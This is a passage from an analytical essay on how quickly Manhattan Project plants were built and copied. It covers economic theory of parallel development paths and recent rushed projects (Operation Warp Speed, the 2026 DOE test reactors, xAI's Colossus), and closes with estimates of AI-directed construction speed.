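Builders finished DR in about 22 months, but it then stood idle for about a year, partly because D had held up better than expected. The commission had intended DR to take over D's water supply when D failed, but D kept running, and its enlarged waterworks could supply less than two-thirds of the water both reactors needed at full power.

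C shows more improvement. It took about as long as B from approval to operation, but it was rated at 750 megawatts, three times B's original power. General Electric enlarged the cooling system and used less graphite per ton of uranium, because its engineers now knew how much reactivity they could spare. The two K reactors, rated at 1,300 megawatts each, or about five times B's original power, took about three years. Each needed roughly 50 percent more graphite than an earlier reactor.

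Measured in construction months per megawatt, every later reactor with a published rating was built faster than B. But this measure also reflects improvements made by physicists and cooling engineers, not just the speed of construction crews. By the end of the 1940s, General Electric was also running the original reactors well above 250 megawatts. Raising their power in small steps added capacity without the wait for a new building.

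No similar comparison of cost is possible, because the wartime accounts combine Hanford's reactors with its separation plants and other facilities.

### Five reactors of one design

The clearest sequence of copies was at Savannah River, in South Carolina, where DuPont built five reactors between 1951 and 1955. All five followed the same basic design, but they were not copies of Hanford because they used heavy water instead of graphite.

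| Reactor | Work began | Completed | First operated | Months to build | Months from completion to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | June 1951 | July 1953 | Dec. 1953 | 25 | 5 |
| P | July 1951 | Oct. 1953 | Feb. 1954 | 27 | 4 |
| L | Oct. 1951 | Feb. 1954 | July 1954 | 28 | 5 |
| K | Oct. 1951 | July 1954 | Oct. 1954 | 33 | 3 |
| C | Feb. 1952 | Feb. 1955 | March 1955 | 36 | 1 |

Each reactor took longer to build than the one before it, whereas crews might be expected to get faster with practice. The five jobs shared workers and suppliers, and they overlapped, so crews could not finish one reactor and apply its lessons to the next. The Korean truce in the summer of 1953 also removed much of the urgency just as R was finished.

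Testing before start-up got shorter, from five months for the first reactor to one month for the fifth and last, probably because of learning. Operators who had already started four reactors knew what to check, and crews could fix problems in the fifth before handing it over.

At Savannah River, DuPont again did work in parallel, as it had at Hanford, and had engineers draw up four layouts at once so that it could choose the best one sooner. Crawford Greenewalt, who had worked on Hanford with Groves and the Chicago physicists, was now DuPont's president. Even with this experience, the R reactor took 30 months from the start of work to operation, compared with 13 for Hanford's B reactor.

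Part of the difference was due to the new design, and part to weaker priority. Hewlett and Duncan record that Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, warned that the program needed priority as the Korean War expansion began, and still worried about it late in 1952. By then the commission was building reactors and diffusion plants at several sites at once, and its projects competed with one another, as the Manhattan Project's had at Thordarson's transformer factory in 1944.

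### The Soviet and British plants

Soviet and British builders knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known in 1942. The Smyth report named the processes that had worked, and a Russian translation appeared in 1946. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on diffusion and then at Los Alamos, also gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb.

| | First reactor | First production reactor | First test | Months from first reactor to test |
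|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Dec. 1942 | Sept. 1944 | July 1945 | 31 |
| Soviet Union | Dec. 1946 | June 1948 | Aug. 1949 | 32 |
| Britain | Aug. 1947 | Oct. 1950 | Oct. 1952 | 62 |

By this measure the Soviet program matched the American one. It was slower when measured from the leaders' decisions to go all out, taking four years from August 1945, compared with 31 months from Roosevelt's approval for the American program. One reason was that the Americans began with plenty of rich ore, while the Soviet Union had few working mines and relied on uranium seized in Germany for its first reactor.

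The Soviet production reactor in the Urals also had troubles that DuPont had listed in 1943. Uranium slugs swelled and jammed, and the aluminum tubes corroded. Early in 1949 the operators had to shut it down to replace the tubes, and workers received heavy radiation doses recovering the fuel. The reactor's channels ran vertically instead of horizontally as at Hanford, so the design was not a straight copy.

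The Soviet diffusion plant had an even harder start. The uranium gas reacted with the insides of the machines, and the first product was not nearly enriched enough for a bomb. Soviet engineers finished enriching it electromagnetically, much as the Americans had used Y-12 to finish K-25's product. The plant did not produce weapons-grade uranium by itself until around the start of the 1950s. Its builders had known that diffusion worked, but not how to make equipment that survived the gas.

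British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off most of the exchange. Hewlett and Duncan describe a 1948 agreement to share some information, its breakdown, and a last attempt that ended after Fuchs was exposed in 1950. The British therefore knew some parts of the process well but had gaps in their knowledge of others.

The British cooled their two production reactors, at Windscale on England's northwest coast, with air instead of water, partly because they worried about what would happen if a water-cooled reactor lost its coolant. Work started in September 1947, and the first reactor ran 37 months later. Shortly before it started up, physicists found they had overestimated how many spare neutrons it would have, so staff trimmed the metal cooling fins on tens of thousands of fuel cans by hand to reduce the amount of neutron-absorbing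 aluminum. DuPont had dealt with a similar shortage in 1944 by loading spare channels with fuel.

Britain built its diffusion plant, at Capenhurst, later, and used plutonium in its first bomb. The government wanted a bomb but limited the resources it would commit, and the program competed with postwar rebuilding for steel and skilled workers. Britain's 62 months reflect weaker urgency as well as missing information.

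### Learning from so few plants

Economists often describe learning by assuming that labor per unit falls by a fixed fraction each time the number built doubles. If the first unit takes *h*₁ hours and each doubling multiplies the labor by *p*, then the *n*th unit takes

*h*ₙ = *h*₁ × *p*^(log₂ *n*)

Portsmouth needed about 54 percent as much labor per stage as K-25 and K-27. If Portsmouth counts as the third site, after Oak Ridge and Paducah, *p* is about 0.67, meaning labor per stage falls by a third with each doubling. If each Oak Ridge extension counts as a plant, Portsmouth was roughly the seventh, and the saving is only a fifth. The estimates differ this much because the curve has only two points, and the formula cannot account for the larger stages.

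The cases where crews went straight from one plant to the next are more useful. The Y-12 extension got its first track running in less time than the original plant had, and K-27 took less than nine months to build. In both cases the builders kept the same suppliers and contractors, and wartime pressure lasted for at least part of the work. Construction of the H reactor began more than three years after B started up, with a different contractor and without one of the main suppliers, and it took longer than B's.

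This pattern suggests that plants are copied fastest while the first builders are still at work. But in these cases, wartime urgency always came with continuity of crews and suppliers, so their effects cannot be separated. Separating them would require a builder who kept the same crews and suppliers without a war, or one who had the same priority but started with new people.

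## What economists and management scholars concluded about parallel paths

In the 1950s, while the Atomic Energy Commission copied plants that already worked, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force, studied how to develop new kinds of weapons. The Air Force liked to specify a whole system at the start and then develop it to plan, but RAND's economists thought it should test several designs first. Their argument became the first real theory of parallel paths. They used the bomb project as an example, although their advice was closer to Conant's plan of May 1942, which took every method to the pilot stage, than to what Groves built.

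### Mr. Optimizer and Mr. Skeptic

In *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958), Klein and Meckling argued that a developer should start with a wide range of possible end products and narrow the choice along the way. According to Lenfle, the paper contrasts two imaginary managers. Mr. Optimizer looks for the best design at the outset. Mr. Skeptic assumes he can't know it yet, so he commits money in stages and reviews what he has learned before each one.

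The evidence came mainly from about fifty case studies of military projects, which Klein summarized in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962). Of six fighter planes, four ended up with different engines than their designers had planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one had the equipment and role its planners had intended. All but two of a dozen radar programs spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

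Klein did not think uncertainty alone justified parallel work. If a design costs $100 million to develop and the manager learns nothing until he has spent it all, he might as well pick the design with the best estimate. He could also pay for a second design as insurance, but economists had long understood that reason for parallel work. RAND's new argument applied when a manager could learn a lot early and cheaply, because he could then buy several prototypes and choose among them. Nelson's 1959 memorandum accordingly recommended parallel paths most strongly when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

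The Manhattan Project doesn't fit this condition well. Groves paid for complete factories, mostly as insurance in case one method failed. Many of their worst faults, such as the dirty oil in Y-12's magnets and the xenon poisoning at Hanford, appeared only at full scale.

### Nelson's use of the bomb project

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, quoted Conant's "slower horse" letter and argued that later events supported the policy. He wrote that the electromagnetic method had looked relatively unpromising early on but produced the material for the first bombs, while gaseous diffusion had looked best but did not produce appreciable amounts until after the war.

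Much of this is wrong. Two of the three bombs exploded in 1945 used plutonium, and the third used uranium that Y-12 was able to produce partly because K-25 had enriched its feed. The early rankings were also less settled than Nelson suggests. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, similarly described an unpromising method that won, and Scherer objects that the methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Those changes are a better argument for parallel construction than a surprise winner, because they would have justified it even if the favorite had won.

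### How many paths are enough

Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) gave the standard definition of a parallel strategy, which is to pursue two or more distinct approaches to one task at the same time when success with any one would be enough. A sequential strategy commits to the approach that looks best and tries another only if it fails. From a study of real projects and a computer simulation, they concluded that managers could collect the data needed to choose between the strategies and that ignoring those data was costly.

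By this definition, uranium and plutonium were parallel paths throughout the war, since either could have fuelled a bomb. S-50 was never a parallel path, and Y-12 and K-25 were parallel only until 1943, when Groves cut K-25's upper stages and left it unable to enrich uranium to bomb grade on its own.

If each of *n* independent paths succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

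1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each path independently has an even chance of success, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A fourth path adds only about 0.06, because it helps only if the other three all fail.

Parallel paths also save time when every path eventually works, as in the estimate for Conant's five routes. On average, *n* random dates divide a period into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so if each path finishes at a random date between 24 and 36 months, the expected first finish is

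24 + 12 ÷ (*n* + 1)

This gives 30 months with one path, 28 with two and 27 with three. According to Lenfle, who credits Hitch and McKean's book, RAND found that the value of adding paths fell quickly beyond three or four.

Whether the third or fourth path is worth its cost depends on the value of time. Scherer works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it finds one and a poor one if it doesn't. With *n* prototypes built at the same time,

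expected cost in millions = 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

expected months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the Air Force has to wait.

| Strategy | Cost ($ million) | Months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
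| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

In this example, two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, once insisted to economists that the quickest approach was always the cheapest. That would be true of the second prototype but not the third, which costs about $650,000 for each month it saves. The fourth costs about $2.2 million for each month it saves, so it would be a bad buy in peacetime, if a month is worth $1 million, but a good one in a war.

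Scherer added the last row because Nelson had compared only strategies that started all the prototypes together. Building prototypes one after another, and stopping at the first good design, costs less than any parallel strategy but takes much longer. It is the best choice in the table if saving a month is worth less than about $500,000.

The numbers change a great deal if the Air Force can't learn anything from a prototype and must complete every design. Each design then costs $90 million on average, so a second one, which still saves 7.2 months, costs $12.5 million per month saved. This is closer to Groves's situation. K-25 cost at least $34 million for each week it brought the uranium bomb forward.

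RAND's limit of three or four also assumes that each path has reasonable odds. If each has a one-in-ten chance, at least one of four paths succeeds only 34 percent of the time, and a tenth path still adds almost 4 percentage points. Scherer considered trials with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, as early drug tests might have. In one of his cases, each trial cost $1,000 and a success was worth $25,000 a year. The most profitable single round had 108 trials. The best two-round plan allowed up to 174, and the second round could be cancelled if the first produced a success. Allowing a second round raised profits substantially, but a third or fourth added little. A laboratory could test 108 samples of something like a diffusion barrier, though nobody could build 108 factories.

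### Shared risks and shared suppliers

These formulas assume that the paths fail or run late for unrelated reasons. Suppose each path still has an even chance, but half of its risk of failure comes from a fault that would stop all of them. There is then a 25 percent chance that everything fails together, and if that doesn't happen, each path works with probability two-thirds:

0.75 × [1 − (1/3)ⁿ]

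Paths can also share delays. Suppose that up to six months of the possible twelve-month delay is common to all paths, and that each path has a further delay of its own of up to six months. With *n* paths, the first is then expected to finish after 27 + 6 ÷ (*n* + 1) months.

| Paths | Chance of success, independent | Chance of success, half the risk shared | First finish in months, independent | First finish in months, half the delay shared |
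|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 28 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.72 | 27 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 26.4 | 28.2 |

No matter how many paths share this risk, the chance that at least one succeeds stays below 0.75, the chance with two fully independent paths. A manager should therefore usually prefer one very different method to several similar ones.

Paths can also delay each other by competing for the same factories and experts, as Y-12 and K-25 did. If every extra path delays all the others by one month, the expected first finish with independent paths is 30 months with one path, 29 with two or three, and 29.4 with four, so the third path saves no time and the fourth delays the finish.

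### Trying several or learning from one

According to Lenfle, the parallel approach disappeared from writing on project management in the late 1960s. It returned in research on modular products in the 1990s, and then in work by a group at the business school INSEAD. In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (2002), Pich, Loch and De Meyer asked when managers should try several paths and when they should learn from one.

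Pich and colleagues distinguish three strategies. Under *instructionism*, the team plans the work in advance, including what to do if particular things go wrong. This is enough when the team knows what could happen and what its actions will do, as when a shipyard builds a cruise ship from familiar parts. Otherwise, the team can use *learning*, revising its understanding of the problem and its plan as surprises come up, or *selectionism*, launching several attempts and keeping whichever works best. Pich and colleagues recommend selectionism when the problem is too complex to analyze, or when learning would take too long or cost too much.

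If a trial takes six months and has an even chance of working, running one trial at a time takes 12 months on average, while running three at a time takes about seven (6 ÷ 0.875). If the first failure teaches the team enough to raise the odds of later trials to 80 percent, running one at a time takes just under ten months. That is still slower than running three at a time, but it uses an average of 1.6 trials instead of 3.4. Sequential trials are therefore attractive when trials are expensive and failures are informative, and parallel trials are attractive when time is very valuable.

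*Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes a plant whose builders had to learn at full scale. An American mining company and a German engineering firm built the first facility to turn iron ore into briquettes with hot, pressurized hydrogen, after testing the process only in a laboratory-scale prototype. Construction began in 1997, and the first phase of start-up went very well in February 1999, but then one fault after another appeared. Before each repair, crews had to spend days cooling the plant and clearing out the explosive gas. The team had prepared detailed lists of risks, but few of the listed problems occurred, and most of the problems that did occur were unexpected. The companies replaced the project's leaders in 2000, and the plant reached successful production in March 2001.

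A general reserve, like B Reactor's spare channels, can cover a fault that nobody has identified, whereas a plan for a specific fault can't.

The Manhattan Project combined parallel development with trial and error. Groves pursued several methods of making bomb material at once, and engineers at each plant learned from its failures, including that of Y-12's first racetrack.

### Combining, adding and switching

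Lenfle returned to the bomb project because he thought earlier writers had wrongly treated parallel paths as competitors from which a manager eventually picks a winner. He found that in 1944 the project's leaders instead combined the enrichment processes, added thermal diffusion after work on the others had started, and moved people at Los Alamos from the plutonium gun to implosion without dropping the uranium gun.

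This is a useful correction, although Groves had planned the main combination in 1943. The earlier theory was also less rigid than Lenfle suggests. Pich and colleagues had already noted that parallel projects could exchange information and so become complements. They did not consider combining the projects' physical output, as happened at Oak Ridge.

Being able to combine partly successful processes can improve the odds of success nearly as much as adding another process. Suppose each process is equally likely to work fully, work partly or fail. With two independent processes, the chance that at least one works fully is 5/9, or 56 percent. If two partial successes can be combined to do the whole job, the chance of success rises to 6/9, or 67 percent. Adding a third process instead would raise it to 70 percent, but would mean paying for a third plant.

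Partial successes can be combined only if they are compatible. Lenfle argues that the enrichment plants could be combined because they all made the same product, uranium with a larger share of uranium-235, and did not otherwise interact. He compares this to modular products, whose parts connect through a few fixed rules, so a designer can change one part without redesigning the rest. The uranium and plutonium routes could not be combined in this way, so the project had to choose between them or finish both.

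Lenfle goes too far when he writes that the plants could be combined without modifying production. The connection between them was simple, but Y-12's crews had to refit tanks, doors and liners before they could use the richer feed.

Lenfle thinks a project also needs leaders who can see all the paths, notice when they can be combined, and have the authority to move people and money between them. Secrecy made this harder in the Manhattan Project, because few people knew about all of the work. Groves and Oppenheimer did, and Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion.

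### One famous success

Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project partly because Nelson and others had already made it the standard example, and they had chosen it partly because it was famous. The project would be much less famous if it had failed. If each path has an even chance of success, a project with three independent paths fails one time in eight, and a project with a single path fails half the time. If historians write only about the successes, both strategies appear to work every time.

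In his reply, Lenfle accepts that the wartime project had almost unlimited resources, but says this does not limit his findings, because the resources let managers try many strategies. He argues that other projects also face uncertainty that nobody can foresee, and can use several paths to deal with it.

Surprises are common in development projects. De Meyer and colleagues cite a study of 60 large engineering projects in which only 45 percent met most of their objectives, and the fighters and radars that RAND studied ran into surprises even in peacetime. But this evidence doesn't show that parallel paths are the best way to handle surprises. Klein admitted that his fifty cases were not a statistical investigation, because finding out what even one development program had cost could take months. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence on how widely people use parallel paths, and his own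 examples, such as the 1,600 materials Edison is said to have tested for lamp filaments, are mostly famous successes.

Oak Ridge shows that managers can combine paths or add one late, but a single case can't show how often this works or what it is usually worth. The argument for paying for several paths therefore rests mainly on arithmetic, which depends on how different the paths are and how much saving a month is worth. According to Lenfle, Nelson advised in 1959 that when time is not very important, a developer should do more research before starting development.

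## Vaccine plants, reactors and data centers built in a hurry since 2020

Nelson's advice to do more research when time is not very important assumes that somebody can judge how much time matters. In three recent American cases, the builders or their backers decided that it mattered a great deal, although the country was not fighting a world war. In 2020 the government wanted vaccines during a pandemic, in 2025 President Trump wanted three new reactors running by the country's 250th birthday, and AI companies want computing capacity before their competitors have it. None of these builders had all of Groves's powers, so the cases suggest which parts of his method work without those powers.

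### Paying for vaccine factories before the results

Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program of 2020 and 2021, was the closest of the three to the Manhattan Project. The government backed several types of COVID-19 vaccine at once (parallel paths) and paid for manufacturing before the clinical trials ended (concurrency). It also had a modern equivalent of the AAA rating in the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets officials put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, count more than 100 uses of the act for all purposes during the pandemic.

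Early manufacturing is a simpler bet than K-25 was. If a vaccine passes its trial, the early doses cost nothing extra, because the government would have bought them anyway. If it fails, they are worthless. Suppose a vaccine has a probability *p* of passing, the early doses cost *C*, and making them early saves *m* months. Then

expected cost per month saved = (1 − *p*) × *C* ÷ (*p* × *m*)

If making $1 billion of doses early would save four months, a vaccine with an even chance of working costs an average of $250 million in wasted doses for each month saved. At an 80 percent chance the cost falls to about $63 million, and at 20 percent it rises to $1 billion. A month of a pandemic surely costs a large economy more than any of these figures, so manufacturing early makes sense even for fairly doubtful vaccines. The case for making several types is weaker if they all target the same part of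 the virus, because one mistake about that part could make them all fail.

The trials still limited how soon a vaccine could be ready. Researchers compare how many vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers fall ill, so they have to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Spending more to enroll twice as many volunteers roughly halves that wait. But it does not shorten the weeks that the body takes to build immunity, just as extra builders at Hanford could not make radioactive fuel decay faster.

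### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

On May 23, 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up a pilot program and approve at least three test reactors, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026). The goal was for each reactor to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. Kathryn Huff, who had run the department's nuclear office under the previous administration, told NPR that research reactors typically take at least two years to build once construction begins (Brumfiel, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, 2026).

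In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 reactor projects from 10 companies. POWER (2025), a trade magazine, reported that applicants needed a mature design, a plan for fuel and waste, and their own money and suppliers. Instead of funding, the department offered a faster way to get permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, normally licenses commercial reactors, but the department has always regulated its own reactors, and it now regulated the companies' test reactors too.

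| Reactor | Company | First critical | Site | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 4, 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory | Taken apart to make room for its successor |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | Utah | About 100 kilowatts of heat by July 1 |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory | – |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | More physics tests planned |
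| Groves-1 | Oklo | August 5 | Texas | Cleared for unrestricted operation by mid-November |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had beaten the goal with four reactors. This count is generous. Deployable's reactor came through a successor program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which the department opened to it only in April. Without that reactor, the third was Aalo's, which went critical at 12:20 a.m. on the last possible day, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). The order was also meant for reactors outside the national laboratories, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), but three of the four were on the grounds of one. Still, the companies built four working reactors by a date that many people in the industry had called a fantasy.

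### How much of a reactor is a critical reactor?

All four reactors first went critical at "zero power", producing almost no heat, as Fermi's pile had in December 1942. Only Valar had gone much further by the deadline. On July 1 it used Ward 250 to run an Nvidia computer. CNA's *Valar nuclear startup partners with Nvidia on data center* (2026) reports the companies' claim that this was the first time a small reactor had powered a data center. The data center was a desktop machine, according to the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Valar Atomics вперше в історії заживив комп'ютер Nvidia від ядерного мікрореактора* (2026). The reactor was running at 37 percent of its maximum.

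Hanford's B Reactor was designed for 2,500 times as much heat as Ward 250 was producing in July. X-10, the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, is a fairer comparison. It took about nine months from ground-breaking to first operation and had a planned maximum of about a megawatt, ten times Ward 250's July output. Valar's founder said his site had been empty nine months before the reactor went critical. Aalo claims eight months, though Freedom Bunker gives about ten, possibly counting from an earlier ground-breaking at the same site. So the companies roughly matched the pace of 1943, but with smaller reactors and eighty years of reactor physics to draw on. The builders of X-10 had only one pile in Chicago to learn from.

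Valar had also rehearsed with a test core, which it took critical in November 2025 at an existing government facility in Nevada. It spent a week there trying ten critical arrangements, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). Los Alamos took a small reactor experiment critical at the same facility in the spring of 2026, before any of the companies' reactors, but did not announce it until July 30. Having an existing building with trained staff helped a good deal, as the K-25 power plant had helped S-50.

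B Reactor shows that a zero-power test can miss serious problems. It went critical on schedule but shut down within hours of its operators raising the power, because xenon-135 had built up in the fuel. Engineers know about xenon today, but leaks, swelling parts and faulty pumps also tend to appear only when a reactor is hot and has been running for a while. Aalo's test reactor checks the fuel without any coolant, while a separate rig without fuel will circulate 60,000 pounds of liquid sodium. Two teams can therefore work at the same time, but neither test can reveal a fault that arises only when hot sodium flows past working fuel. To look for such faults, Aalo plans a full-power reactor and a 100-hour endurance run. That is about eleven half-lives of xenon-135, so xenon at least would have time to level off.

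Trump's goal of criticality by July 4 also influenced what the companies built, because it gave them good reason to leave cooling and power generation for later. Groves needed plutonium, so a pile that only went critical would not have been enough for him. Aalo built its zero-power reactor separately from the power plant it wants to sell. Antares took Mark-0 apart and plans to run its successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

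### Eleven entries for three places

The department's best decision was probably to choose eleven projects when it needed three. Three of the eleven, or 27 percent, were critical by the date. If each project independently has that chance, the odds that at least three succeed depend heavily on how many start:

| Projects chosen | Chance of at least three, at 27 percent each | Chance of at least three, at 50 percent each |
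|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | 13% | 50% |
| 8 | 38% | 86% |
| 11 | 61% | 97% |

The 27 percent is known only in hindsight, and some of the eleven projects may never have been close to ready for July. But even with much better odds, three projects would have been too few to count on three successes. RAND's rule that the value of extra paths falls quickly after three or four applies when one success is enough, so a manager who needs three has to start with more.

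Extra entries also cost the government little, because the companies paid for their own reactors, but all the designs depended on the same pool of reviewers. Brumfiel reports that around 30 experts from the department and about a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the 11 designs, fewer than four per reactor. The department had asked universities for volunteers to speed up the safety reviews, according to NPR (2025). Investors' money could not quickly produce more people able to check a reactor's safety case, and Groves had a similar problem because few chemists understood diffusion barriers.

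### The rules that went

The department also rewrote its own rules for these reactors. It did this over the fall and winter of 2025 and shared the results with the companies but not the public. Brumfiel obtained copies and found that the new orders were about 750 pages shorter, leaving roughly a third of the original text. Among the changes:

- The department dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can.
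- It no longer required a named engineer to be responsible for each critical safety system.
- It replaced seven security directives, over 500 pages in all, with a single order of 23 pages.
- It changed a ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers to advice that companies "should" avoid them.
- It raised the dose that triggers an official accident investigation from two to four times the legal limit.

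The last change was that the department put the orders on a public website, as NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported in February. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, doubted that the cuts would save time, since detailed rules tell a company how to comply. Huff thought the dose principle was worth reconsidering because the industry often applied it too strictly, but she objected to doing so in secret.

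It is hard to say how many months the shorter rules saved, but changing the regulator probably saved more. The NRC once took almost 42 months to review a NuScale design, although that was a much bigger job because the design was for a commercial plant. Valar also started building before its safety approvals came through. Its founder says the site was empty in mid-September 2025. The department approved Valar's preliminary safety analysis the following February and the final one on April 23, eight weeks before the reactor went critical. This was concurrency again, but construction overlapped with safety approval instead of research, and Valar's investors would have lost their money if the department had refused.

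A reactor that has run only at zero power contains very little radioactive waste, so the looser rules have posed little risk so far. The risk will grow when companies run reactors at full power for months.

### After the deadline

By late November 2026, four of the original eleven projects had gone critical. Oklo's reactor, the fourth, missed the July 4 deadline by a month, and World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported on November 12 that the department had cleared the last hold on its operation. Others are well behind. In Exchange Monitor's *Advanced nuclear companies confident of meeting July 4 deadline*, a Radiant executive expected the company's reactor to reach full power in the summer of 2026, but on November 19 Radiant was still going through the department's readiness review and had not loaded fuel. Its task was harder than that of the companies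 that finished in July, because the same approval also covers full-power operation. Deep Fission, which wants to put its reactor underground, had only just received approval of its safety design when Oklo started up in August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* (2026) defends the program as a return to prototypes. Earlier nuclear companies often went straight from paper designs to a full-scale plant for a paying customer, and so found every fault when it was most expensive to fix. This is a good argument, and it implies that the program is nearly the opposite of what Groves did in November 1942, when he skipped the pilot stage for his biggest plants, and much closer to the cheap prototypes that RAND's economists recommended.

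The commercial plants have yet to come. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, cite experts who think it could be years before there are enough small reactors to supply a meaningful amount of electricity. The companies will still need NRC licenses to sell power. In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets them use test data from the department's program. The NRC's chairman wants to complete the first review of a new design in about 18 months and repeat reviews in 12. Even if the NRC meets that target, a company that applied with a new design at the end of November 2026 would wait until the spring of 2028 for its license. It would also need fuel, customers and money for a much larger plant.

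The program received almost no priority over other work. The Air Force flew Valar's reactor from California to Utah, but nobody moved machinists between factories or delayed other customers' orders. Reactors this small probably did not need such priority, but a program to build hundreds of them would have to compete with other buyers for fuel and components.

### Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a large cluster of AI chips, in just over four months. Berg and Ho write that people in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. xAI was faster mainly because it started with ready-made chips and an existing building, which let it skip most of the site preparation and construction that normally come before computers are installed. It also did not need to build a second kind of cluster in case the first failed, because the chips already worked.

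Colossus is therefore a better parallel for K-27 or S-50 than for K-25 or Hanford. Its builders had plenty of money and were assembling and connecting proven equipment, with no research on the critical path. It does not show that a factory for an untried process could be ready in four months.

The harder part of a data center to build is its power supply. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch estimate, based on historical examples, that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. In a July 2025 essay, they consider what a government could do if it concentrated America's AI chips in one project. They calculate that such a project could need 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027, more than New York City uses on average. They think this would be manageable, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use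 the Defense Production Act to claim it.

That is Groves's solution, and it has the same drawback as in 1944. The project would take 84 percent of those new gas plants, and the customers waiting for them would have to go without, as Duriron's did when the Army took its valves. Berg and Ho reply in part that much of the power was going to data centers anyway, and that the government could spread the loss across a large region. But priority is most useful when the factories filling the orders can also expand. Cancian and colleagues calculated in 2020 that replacing America's stocks of major weapons would take an average of 13.8 years at normal production rates and 8.4 at emergency ones. Even the emergency rate is nothing like a wartime pace. Systems with civilian equivalents, such as trucks, did better.

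By mid-2026, CNA reports, private companies were also building their own power plants, mostly gas, on the data center's side of the electricity meter to avoid permits, public consultation and the queue for a grid connection. This suggests that connection and permission were delaying them at least as much as construction. Local opposition has grown too. In a June poll, only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of data center construction. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that at least 75 large American projects were frozen or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 because of local protests and environmental limits, though that figure is second-hand and combines delays with cancellations. The Army, by contrast, could condemn the land it wanted in 1942.

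The new reactors will not close the gap soon. Aalo's commercial plant would combine five 10-megawatt reactors, so supplying the 7.4 gigawatts in Berg and Ho's scenario would take 148 plants, or 740 reactors. Aalo hopes to finish its first power-producing reactor by the end of 2026 and to generate electricity at commercial scale in 2027.

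## What the precedent implies for facilities that AI would design and direct

Groves's contractors took 32 months to bring K-25 from approval to full operation, and 26 months to do the same for the B Reactor. In AI-directed construction, AI systems would do the design, planning and supervision while people or robots did the physical work. How much sooner the two plants could have been running with AI direction depends on how many of those months were spent on thinking rather than physical work, and the wartime dates are good enough for a rough estimate. Most people who compare AI with the Manhattan Project don't attempt one, and instead invoke its budget, its urgency or just its name.

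### Ten times the output, two to four times the speed

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published for comment, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI will master thinking work before it can run capable robots. AI's first large effect on industry would therefore come through human workers, who would carry phones or other sensors. AI systems would advise each worker in real time, improve how whole factories run and coordinate complicated projects.

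They estimate the gain by multiplying three guesses. Typical workers would come close to the best ones (a gain of about 2 times), typical firms would come close to the best-run ones (about 3 times), and people whose thinking work AI had taken over would move to manual jobs (about 2 times). The product is 12, which they round to 10.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how fast industry could grow is much lower, and it applies to a later stage, when AI controls robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies. They start from American manufacturing in 2022, which added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note misprints trillions as billions.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI control might cut this by a factor of 2 to 4, to between 6 and 12 months. Combining the gains from better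 workers and better firms would suggest a factor of 6, but they think that is too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. They put the first doublings at "a few years" in one place and about a year in another, so the range is rough.

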